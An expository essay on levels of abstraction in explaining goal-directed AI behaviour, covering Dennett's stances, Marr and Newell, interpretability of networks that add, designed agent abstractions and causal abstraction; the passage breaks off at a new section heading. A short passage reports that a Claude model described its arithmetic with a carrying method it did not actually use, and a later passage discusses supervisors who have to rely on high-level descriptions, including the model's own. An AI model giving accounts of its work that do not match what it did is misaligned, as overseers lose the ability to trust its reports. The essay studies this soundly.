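# Levels of abstraction in explaining goal-directed behaviour in artificial systems

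## What a level of abstraction is

A level of abstraction is a choice about which features of a system to describe and which to leave out. Any computer can be described at several levels. An engineer can describe a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) as numbers changing inside chips, a programmer can describe it as a procedure that extends a text piece by piece, and a user can describe it as an assistant trying to answer a question. All three are describing the same machine, but they need different information to make predictions, and their predictions fail in different circumstances. Only the user's description includes a goal. Whether AI systems have goals, and what evidence would show it, depends a good deal on how descriptions like the user's relate to the more detailed ones.

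Most of the vocabulary for this question is older than language models. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists developed it using simpler examples, often chess computers.

### One chess program, described three ways

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. One way is to start from the physical state of the circuits and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a reply. Dennett called this the physical stance. He thought it would work in principle but that nobody should try it, because there would be too many relevant variables for any calculator to handle. People ordinarily use the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, anyone can predict that an unplugged computer will not answer, a prediction they could not make from knowledge of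 chess.

A person who has the program can instead take the design stance and work through its instructions by hand. A typical search procedure lists the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches and picks the move whose worst outcome scores best. The design stance leaves out the physics, so it predicts the move correctly only as long as the hardware works properly. It can also be finer or coarser. The smallest working parts can be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole modules that generate strategies and test their consequences.

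An opponent who knows neither the circuits nor the program can still try to predict the machine's moves by supposing that it has information about where the pieces stand, aims at checkmate, and will play the best move given both. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He reported that by 1971 the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, and that the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope of avoiding defeat.

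The intentional stance leaves out how the program arrives at its move, which limits what we can predict with it. Its predictions fail when the program plays badly, and they do not single out a move when several are equally good. They also depend on the predictor's own skill at chess. An amateur facing a much stronger program cannot predict its next move, though he can predict with some confidence who will win.

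### Choosing observables

In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) made the loose idea of a level precise by defining a level of abstraction as any finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated set of possible values, plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Two researchers who both write *h* for a person's height, one in feet and the other in metres, are using the same variable but different observables.

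The system limits which combinations of values occur. If four observables record the colours of the four traffic lights at a junction, their definitions allow all four to be green at once, but a working junction never shows that combination. Floridi and Sanders call the rule that picks out the combinations the system permits its "behaviour". An observer can therefore choose which observables to record, but not which values they take.

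Some choices of variables are also much worse than others. In Floridi and Sanders's "files-chess" example, a spectator can see only which column of the board each piece occupies. A rook that moves up its column seems to stand still, a bishop's move looks just like a rook's, and captures seem to happen at random. The game looks random only because the spectator's variables leave out what decides the outcome. A second spectator who sees only the rows has the same problem, but the two can reconstruct the whole game by pooling their records.

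A level of abstraction is a choice of observables. It is sometimes confused with levels of composition, which order things as parts and wholes, as when transistors make up chips and chips make up computers, or with levels of scale, which order things by size or duration. A computer's weight and the move it plays both belong to the whole machine, but the courier, who observes the weight, and the opponent, who observes the move, use different levels of abstraction. The opponent's level can also mix scales by including both the arrangement of the entire board and a single stored bit that records whose turn it is. Floridi and Sanders think that a hierarchy of levels built into reality may be untenable, and they defend levels only as a method of analysis.

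When two levels of abstraction describe the same system, the more detailed one is the low level and the less detailed one is the high level. Often a function maps low-level states to high-level states. For example, if an engineer records the wavelength of a traffic light and a driver records red, amber or green, the function maps every wavelength within a certain band to "red". A function that maps many low-level states to one high-level state is called a coarse-graining. In the chess computer, a great many patterns of voltage store the same board position, and the coarse-graining maps them all to that position.

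A high-level property is multiply realisable when many different low-level arrangements can produce it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness that includes a general account of levels, gives the example of sorting a list of names. Several algorithms can do this, and each can be carried out by Python code on a laptop or by a person rearranging index cards. The report cautions that multiple realisability does not show that any material could produce the property.

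### Marr, Newell and Dennett compared

Dennett's stances are one of three schemes that writers on AI still use, often as if they were interchangeable. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed another in *Vision* (1982). His computational level covers what a system computes and why that computation is appropriate to the task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, and the implementational level covers their physical realisation. Marr insisted that the computational level was essential. He argued that nobody could understand stereopsis, the perception of depth from two eyes, just by thinking about neurons, because the explanation also needs facts about the problem the neurons solve.

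The computer scientist Allen Newell presented the third scheme, *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He began with the hierarchy that computer engineers already used. It rose from devices through circuits, logic and registers to the symbol level, which contains programs, and then to a configuration level, which describes the machine as processors, memories and switches. Newell proposed another level, the knowledge level, directly above the symbol level and beside the configuration level. At this level the system is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals, and its behaviour follows one law, which Newell called the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

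The usual match between the schemes groups the computational level, the knowledge level and the intentional stance at the top, with algorithms in the middle and hardware at the bottom. This match is rough, and four questions about the chess program give a more detailed comparison.

| Question about the chess program | Marr | Newell | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which move serves its purpose? | Computational | Knowledge level | Intentional stance |
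| By what procedure does it find a move? | Algorithmic | Symbol level | Design stance |
| Which working parts carry out the procedure? | Implementational | Register, logic and circuit levels | Design stance |
| What is the matter itself doing, including when it fails? | Implementational | Device level, in part | Physical stance |

The lower rows differ because Dennett sorts descriptions by whether they rely on function. A wiring diagram that labels each resistor with its function belongs to the design stance, while Marr would count it as implementation. The number of levels is also partly a matter of convenience. Marr and Poggio listed four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, with a separate level for the mechanisms between an algorithm and the hardware.

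The disagreement in the top row matters more for goals. A sorting routine can be described at the computational level as putting names in order. Chandaria and colleagues follow common usage in calling this the system's goal, but they mean only the task it performs. Newell and Dennett mean something stronger, a state of affairs that explains which actions the system selects, given what it knows. Treating a sorting routine as wanting alphabetical order and believing that "Baker" comes before "Cook" adds nothing useful.

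Chandaria and colleagues also equate Marr's computational level with a system's input-output behaviour. The history of Marr's scheme suggests that the two are not fully equivalent. His collaborator Tomaso Poggio recalls that they started from a list of levels, drawn from earlier work on the fly's visual system, with behaviour at the top. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Even a complete record of what a fly does would not explain why doing it solves the fly's problem.

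A complete description of a machine at the circuit or program level, together with its starting state and inputs, determines what it will do next, but a knowledge-level description often does not. Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he will have to marry. A reader can know everything the princess knows and wants without being able to tell which door she chose. Newell called this gap radical incompleteness and accepted it as inherent to the knowledge level.

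### Claims about the system or strategies of an observer

Newell held that the levels of a computer exist as much as anything does, and are "not just a point of view". He argued that we can describe any object by its mass alone, but we can describe an electronic circuit as a system of logic gates only if it behaves like one, and most circuits do not. We therefore discover something about a circuit when we find that it has a logic level. Newell likewise proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

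Dennett took the opposite view in 1971. He wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and one person can, without inconsistency, switch between the intentional stance as a machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner, and the physical stance as its repairman.

Newell had read Dennett and thought they were describing exactly the same class of systems, but that they differed over whether the levels were real, since Dennett left them in the eye of the observer. Their views are closer than this suggests. Newell himself defined knowledge as whatever someone can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour, and he denied that any physical structure in the machine is the knowledge. But he also held that such ascriptions can be wrong in a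 definite way, which Dennett's early account does not emphasise. When a programmer explains that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repeated positions, she means that no amount of processing by the program as it stands would produce the saving move. Thomas Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* uses a similar idea to classify programs, counting a system as predictable at the knowledge level if the principle of rationality can be used to predict its behaviour.

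Marr's scheme falls between these positions. His levels are kinds of explanation that a scientist needs, but there is a fact about which algorithm a brain or program runs. Floridi and Sanders complain that Marr and Dennett both treat their preferred level of explanation as the right one without defending the choice. This seems unfair to Dennett's 1971 paper, in which he justifies adopting a stance on the grounds that it works.

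### Causes, policies and utilities

To define "works" precisely, it helps to have the idea of a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules that determine each one from its causes. A small causal model of a chess program under time pressure might have three variables: the minutes left on the clock, the number of moves the program looks ahead, and the strength of its play. The time left determines how far the program looks ahead, which determines how well it plays.

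An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Suppose a programmer forces the look-ahead down to two moves. The model predicts weak play, even with an hour on the clock. A spectator who sees a two-move look-ahead can infer that time is short, but the programmer who imposed it cannot. A correct causal model distinguishes these two cases, which correlations alone do not.

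A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Part of a chess program's policy might be "open with the king's pawn three times in five, and otherwise with the queen's pawn". A policy contains no goal, because it specifies only what the system does in each situation and not why.

Theorists represent a goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a player who maximises the average is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with even chances of winning and losing, since both are worth ½. If a draw is worth only ⅓, the same player should gamble. These numbers differ from the scores that a program assigns to positions during its search. A programmer can change those scores to improve the program's play without changing the value of winning.

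Newell was suspicious of using utility functions to fill the gaps in his account. A theorist can always get a definite choice by assigning the agent preferences over every combination of circumstances. But the preferences then determine each action directly, and the agent's knowledge of how actions lead to goals no longer explains anything, which Newell saw as abandoning the project.

### Why goals go at the top

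Two chess programs can share no code and run on different chips, and an opponent can still treat both as trying to win. This is multiple realisability again, and it is one reason people put goals at the highest level. The other reason is that an observer needs to know little about the internal workings of a good enough program, because its moves depend almost entirely on its aim and the position on the board, which the opponent can see. Newell traced this idea to his colleague Herbert Simon, who held that a system's inner structure is hidden when it adapts well to its task. A goal is also fairly stable, so an observer who has inferred it from past games can use it in new ones.

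On Newell's account, a goal corresponds at the symbol level to data structures and the processes that use them. He thought that what looks uniform at the knowledge level would probably turn out to be many interlocking parts at the symbol level. An engineer could therefore search a program for the piece that is its goal, find no such piece, and still predict the program's behaviour well by assuming it has that goal.

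Writers disagree about what to conclude in that case. In 1971 Dennett saw no further question to settle, because calling the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" makes no difference to the calculation (he later gave a more realist answer in "Real Patterns"). Floridi and Sanders describe learning software that counts as an agent to a user who sees only how it interacts with its surroundings, but as a mere follower of fixed rules to someone who reads its code. They treat both verdicts as correct, each at its own level. This is hard to reconcile with the view that agency is a property of the software, because the software is the same in both cases.

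Successful prediction is also easy in some cases. If we say that a stone wants to stay where it is, we will nearly always predict its behaviour correctly. If correct prediction were enough for having a goal, everything would have goals, as everything has mass, and attributing one to a chess program would convey very little. Newell's contrast between mass and logic gates suggests adding conditions. For instance, the high-level description might also have to give correct answers about the effects of interventions, or predict the system's future without the details it leaves out. It is difficult to say which such conditions make a goal description true of a system and which only make it convenient for the person using it.

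## Explanations that join several levels

Addition is a good test case for explanations that join several levels, because nobody disputes the right answer and a network that learns to add can be small enough to analyse in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

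### A small network, from function to neurons

At the highest level, the network computes the function (a + b) mod 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. Someone who knows the function can predict the finished network's answers but cannot explain how it adds pairs it never saw in training.

The network's algorithm explains this because it represents each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, adding 1 to the number turns the angle by k/113 of a circle. Adding 113 makes k full turns, so 150 and 37, which differ by 113, have the same angle. To add a and b, the network combines the sines and cosines of their angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the corresponding identity for sines. It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is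 2πk/113. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

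The neurons carry this out in groups. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in their activity. For example, 44 neurons work at frequency 14, and their connections to the output carry almost only the sine and cosine of that frequency.

The interventions are stronger evidence for this explanation than the fit of the formulas alone, since curves could also fit a network that works in some other way. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and it got just as many sums right. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%.

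Knowing the algorithm also made it possible to detect changes during training that did not show in the network's answers. The network memorised its training pairs early on but did badly on all the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quite suddenly began to get them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final network used, they could measure how much earlier versions relied on those frequencies. They found that the new circuit (the set of connected parts that does the calculation) had been forming since about pass 1,400, long before the jump.

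This required working back from a finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, notes that such measures typically come from the completed mechanism, and Nanda and colleagues could not say in advance when a jump would happen. But the review also describes a case in which knowledge of mechanisms led to a new prediction. According to one theory, grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The theory predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or fall back from generalising to memorising, and experiments confirmed this.

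### One function, and perhaps two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other networks that learn modular addition use it too. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The two differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes to later steps. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the inputs, as the Clock requires. The other had fixed attention and could not multiply in this way.

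"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza. Like the Clock, it places the numbers around a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on, which ordinary neurons can do without multiplying.

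The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite points. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the fixed-attention network. On one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Both complete networks add correctly, so comparing their answers would not distinguish them.

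McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute how different the two algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number below 91 (7 × 13) from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no such factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that are neighbours on its own circle, and only the right answer fits well in all the sets.

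The same group made a stronger claim in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock and found that the inputs to its neurons formed the flat disc expected of the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. Not all researchers have adopted this view, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock.

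This disagreement is partly about words, because whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail we include in an algorithm. But whether the standard network adds the angles before its middle layer is a question of fact, and the later measurements count against the original answer. They don't fully settle it, since the two networks also differed a lot on Zhong and colleagues' tests, and a full account would have to explain both results. The middle level of this explanation is the least secure, even though the network is tiny and we know for certain what function it computes.

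### Addition in a production language model

A chatbot learns to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds two numbers and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, suppose the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5. Only 95 fits both. The rough path can be off by several units without affecting the answer.

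When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. Following that method does give 95, so it justifies the answer, but it does not describe what the model did. Most likely, the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition in whatever way helped it predict the next piece of text.

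A system's description of itself is a further level of description. It may not match the mechanism, so it should be tested in the same way as any other description. Suppose a model says it carried a digit when adding two numbers. If it did, changing its internal record of the carried digit should change the tens digit of the answer but not the last digit. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. One arithmetic example cannot show how often self-descriptions are wrong.

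Other language models add in ways that partly resemble both Claude and the small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *a geometric calculator*, describes an addition module that works out several remainders in parallel. In Goodfire's account of 6 + 8, the module finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the sum's last digit, so Goodfire's description could be a more detailed account of something like Claude's second path, though the similarity is only suggestive.

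A language model can also compute a modular sum without using a modular algorithm. Finding the month six months after August, for example, is addition modulo 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the open model Llama-3.1-8B first does the ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for days and hours, and the study traced part of that mechanism to 28 neurons. Someone who knew only what function the model computes might have expected a separate mechanism for each cycle.

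### An agent whose levels are designed

In these cases the researchers had to discover the algorithm after training. Engineers who build an agent by hand can write down both levels and the connection between them, then prove that the levels fit together. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) show how in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*. Each level is an action theory, a set of logical statements about what is true at the start, when each action is possible, and what each action changes.

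Suppose a delivery robot has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The low-level theory includes individual roads, closures and the weather, and its actions are taking a road, unloading, and getting a signature. The high-level theory includes only major routes, and its actions are taking a route and delivering.

A refinement mapping connects the high-level theory to the low-level one by assigning each high-level action a low-level program that carries it out, and each high-level fact a low-level condition. For instance, "take route A" becomes "take some road to junction L1, then some road from there to the end of the route", and "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature". A shipment counts as priority if it is marked express or the weather is bad. Low-level rules keep express shipments off the roads to junction L3, which is on route B, so priority shipments cannot take route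 B in the high-level theory.

The high-level theory may leave some facts open, and so may the low-level one. Call each complete way of filling in the facts a scenario. A high-level scenario matches a low-level one if they agree on every high-level fact, if a high-level action is possible in the first exactly when its program can run in the second, and if they still match after any such action. Banihashemi and colleagues use this to define two properties:

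- The high-level theory is a *sound* abstraction if every low-level scenario has a matching high-level scenario.
- It is a *complete* abstraction if every high-level scenario has a matching low-level scenario.

Soundness means that if the high-level theory proves a plan will work, some low-level version of that plan works. The robot can plan "route A, route C, deliver" and then fill in the roads for each step separately, without having to change an earlier choice. Completeness means that the high-level theory leaves open only possibilities that the low-level theory allows.

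The high-level theory of the delivery robot is sound but not complete. The low-level theory includes the fact that shipment 123 is express, but the high-level theory leaves out whether it has priority. The high-level theory therefore allows the robot to take route A and then route B, which the low-level theory rules out. Adding the missing fact about priority and a full list of which places the routes connect makes the abstraction complete.

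A monitoring program can also use the mapping in reverse to explain what the robot has done. If the robot took one road from the warehouse to L1 and another from L1 to L2, the program can report that the robot took route A. This works only if the low-level record matches a single sequence of high-level actions. If the same low-level step could carry out either of two high-level actions, we cannot tell from that step which one the robot performed. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore require different high-level actions to have programs that cannot be confused with each other.

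Writing a good mapping is difficult, and engineers often choose high-level actions that hide too much. *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2026) proposes building the abstraction in small steps, with automatic checks that reject a faulty step and explain the fault. A frequent fault is an action whose low-level versions lead to different high-level results. In the paper's travel-booking example, paying for a hotel room adds 100 reward points if the customer's reward plan has been applied. If "book a room" covered payment both with and without the plan, its effect on the points balance would vary. The engineer would have to split the action in two or add a high-level fact that distinguishes the cases.

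This is the clearest of the three cases but the least like a modern AI system. The designers supply both theories, the mapping and the goal of delivering the shipment, none of which comes with a trained network.

### Starting from circuits or from behaviour

Researchers have recently tried to bring the same kind of order to the study of trained networks. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) sorts tools from neuroscience and AI research by Marr's three levels and argues that we need all three to connect a network's structure with its behaviour. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models at Different Levels of Analysis* (Ku et al., 2025) uses Marr's levels to organise methods that psychologists developed for studying people. Both are mostly frameworks for choosing methods, and they leave open how to tell whether an explanation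 at one level fits an explanation at another.

Researchers also disagree about where to begin. The case for starting with circuits is that behaviour can hide important differences in mechanism. Two networks that give the same answers may work differently, and a network can build a new mechanism over thousands of training passes while its answers stay the same. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make the related argument, in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, that a sudden improvement in performance does not show that a model has a new internal organisation. In one set of models, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% as the models grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To show that the larger model had a new internal organisation, researchers would need to find a simpler description of its internals that still predicts what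 it does.

The case for starting with behaviour is that a large network has too many circuits to study without some idea of what they are for. Even though Nanda and colleagues knew exactly which function their network computed, their analysis took a great deal of manual work. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark that a faithful description of a production model apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Errors can narrow the search. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59* noticed that the small model Gemma-2-2B ranks 8 above the correct answer, 1, for 15 mod 7. Subtracting 7 from 15 gives 8, so the mistake suggests what to look for before anyone examines the network's internals.

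The best work studies both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) measured which digits language models get wrong when they add, and trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. They concluded that the models look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. A model that writes its answer from the left has to choose the hundreds digit before it has written the tens or the ones. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether to carry into the hundreds depends on the ones, which are two digits ahead. Only a digit sum of 9 causes this problem when adding two numbers, but adding three or more can produce larger carries, which make more digit sums ambiguous. This is why models that add two numbers fairly well fail when there are more numbers to add.

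### Levels for prediction, repair and oversight

The highest level is usually best for predicting what a system will do when it works well. We can predict that the small network will answer 37 to 100 + 50 without knowing the trigonometry it uses. But we usually need to know the algorithm to predict mistakes, because methods that agree on most inputs can fail on different ones. For example, the Pizza algorithm is weakest on opposite numbers, and one-digit lookahead is weakest when a carry depends on digits further along.

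To repair a system, an engineer needs a description detailed enough to include the part that has to change. If a road closes, the robot's engineer can often choose another road and leave the high-level plan alone. Changes to neural networks are harder to isolate. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found that in networks trained on both addition and subtraction, some circuits serve both operations. An engineer who fixed an addition error by altering such a circuit might break subtraction, and could not foresee this from a description of the addition algorithm alone.

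A supervisor needs a high-level description because she wants to know whether the robot delivered the parcel or used a forbidden route, and she cannot read every low-level step. How far she can trust that description depends on how it is linked to the lower level. If the abstraction is sound, she can trust the high-level theory when it rules something out. If it is also incomplete, as in the delivery example, she may worry about a trip on route B that could never happen, but this is only a false alarm. An abstraction that is complete but not sound is more dangerous. In a small example from Banihashemi and colleagues (2024), the high-level theory rules out an action that the low-level theory allows in some scenarios.

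Soundness covers only behaviour that the mapping can describe. If the robot could drive halfway along a route and turn back, and no high-level action included such a trip, the high-level record would stop at the last action that the mapping covers. Banihashemi and colleagues can rule this out by also requiring every possible low-level sequence to be part of some high-level one. Supervisors of a language model have no such guarantee, and the easiest high-level description to get is the model's own.

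## Causal abstraction

Unlike the delivery robot, a trained network comes with no high-level description, so researchers have to propose one and then show that it fits. Causal abstraction defines this fit precisely, as a relation between two causal models of the same system. The relation holds when the high-level model predicts the same effects of interventions as the low-level model it summarises. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) ask whether a model of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions is faithful to a model of the person's neurons. This question is easier to understand through a simpler case, in which the high-level model turned out to be wrong.

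### Total cholesterol

Medical researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. They tested this by assigning patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it.

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) trace the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

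In a made-up example, each extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk score by 3, and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 2. One diet adds 10 units of LDL and another adds 10 units of HDL. Both raise total cholesterol by 10, but the LDL diet raises the risk score by 30 and the HDL diet lowers it by 20. A model in which total cholesterol is the only cause must predict the same effect for both diets, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Collecting more data would not help, because raising total cholesterol by 10 has no single effect. The same problem would arise if HDL had no effect on risk, since the two diets would still have different effects.

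Total cholesterol is still a good measurement, and it may even predict heart disease among people whose diets nobody has changed. It is unsuitable only as a variable to intervene on. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease has to treat LDL and HDL as separate variables. Alternatively, total cholesterol would have a definite effect if interventions were restricted to diets that change LDL and HDL in the same fixed proportion.

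### The commuting condition

A general definition needs two functions. The first, τ (tau), is the coarse-graining from low-level to high-level states. The other, ω (omega), maps each low-level intervention to a high-level intervention. Write run(L, i) for the state that the low-level model L produces under intervention i, and run(H, j) for the state that the high-level model H produces under intervention j. Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

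τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

On the left, we intervene at the low level and then summarise the result. On the right, we first translate the intervention into high-level terms and then apply it to the high-level model. The two routes commute if they always give the same high-level state. When chance is involved, each route gives a probability distribution over states, and the two distributions must be equal.

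In the cholesterol case, ω maps both diets to the same high-level intervention, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The left-hand side differs because the diets have different effects on heart disease, so no high-level model can satisfy the equation for both.

Sums and averages do work when every part has the same total effect. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for linear models with many causes and many effects, where the high-level model keeps only the average cause and the average effect. For example, suppose each unit of one cause adds 3 to effect A and 1 to effect B, while each unit of another adds nothing to A and 4 to B. Both causes then add 4 per unit in total. Setting the causes to 1 and 3 produces effects of 3 and 13, and setting both to 2 produces effects of 6 and 10. The average effect is 8 either way, so setting the average cause to 2 always gives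 the same average effect. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because they contribute 3 and −2.

The proof assumes that each intervention on the causes sets all of them at once. Setting one cause and letting the others vary would not fix the average, so that intervention would have no high-level counterpart.

Rubenstein and colleagues also put two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level intervention that carries it out. And if one low-level intervention consists of another plus some further settings, their high-level counterparts must be related in the same way. For example, if two low-level variables always cancel out when nobody intervenes, doing nothing has the same result as setting their sum to 0. Without the second requirement, a modeller could map the low-level "do nothing" to the high-level "set the sum to 0", and the high-level model would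 then describe an untouched system as one that had been intervened on.

When a transformation is exact, Rubenstein and colleagues think we can treat the high-level variables as causes in their own right, not merely as functions of the "truly" causal variables underneath. They say that a statement like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only then. Exactness is always relative to a list of allowed interventions, which limits how strongly this supports the reality of high levels. They point out that their own examples would stop being exact if the list were longer.

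### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive. Under its definition, a causal model of a thermostat and a causal model of a chess game can be exact transformations of each other if neither allows interventions and each has only one possible starting condition. Each model then always ends in one particular state, so it is enough for τ to map every state of the thermostat to the final state of the chess game, or the reverse. They rule this out with uniform transformation, which requires the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level starting conditions.

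The freedom to choose ω also allows models with different causal structures to count as transformations of each other. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, but the two are unconnected in another. The only allowed interventions on the connected model set the switch, and the only ones on the unconnected model set the switch and lamp both on or both off. The resulting states are the same, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp in only one of them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a similar example in which a high-level model counts as an exact transformation despite losing the causal link it was supposed to describe.

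To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern define a τ-abstraction, in which τ determines ω. We translate a low-level intervention by listing all the low-level states that agree with its settings and applying τ to each one. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation is to set those variables to those values. If not, the intervention has no translation and the modeller must leave it out. In the lamp example τ changes nothing, so "set the switch" can only translate to itself, and the trick no longer works. A τ-abstraction must also have a low-level state for every high-level state, so that the high-level model cannot include possibilities that the low-level model lacks.

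A τ-abstraction can exclude some interventions, but a *strong* abstraction has to allow every high-level intervention, and the two models have to match under every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the difference with a grid of 100 × 100 pixels. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. No intervention on the pixels can therefore set the upper count to 5,000 and the left count to 0. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if we only set both counts together, to compatible values, but it is not a strong one.

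A model of a falling object's energy falls short of being a causal abstraction in another way. The low-level variables are the object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, so it translates to no intervention at the high level. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both energies. The high-level model is usable only if we exclude interventions on mass alone, for instance by always setting all three low-level variables together.

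A *constructive* abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable summarises a separate group of low-level variables. The high-level model may also ignore a leftover group. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three blocs of 33, where the members of a bloc respond to campaign advertisements in the same way. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with three bloc totals and the final count with the name of the winner. They say this becomes a constructive abstraction once we also allow interventions on whole blocs. The pixel counts are not a constructive abstraction, because a pixel in the top left corner is included in both counts.

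Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given perhaps "a few minor technical conditions", but had not proved it. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) offer examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. It is hard to say whether these examples refute the conjecture, because Beckers and Halpern never specified those conditions.

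### Measuring the error

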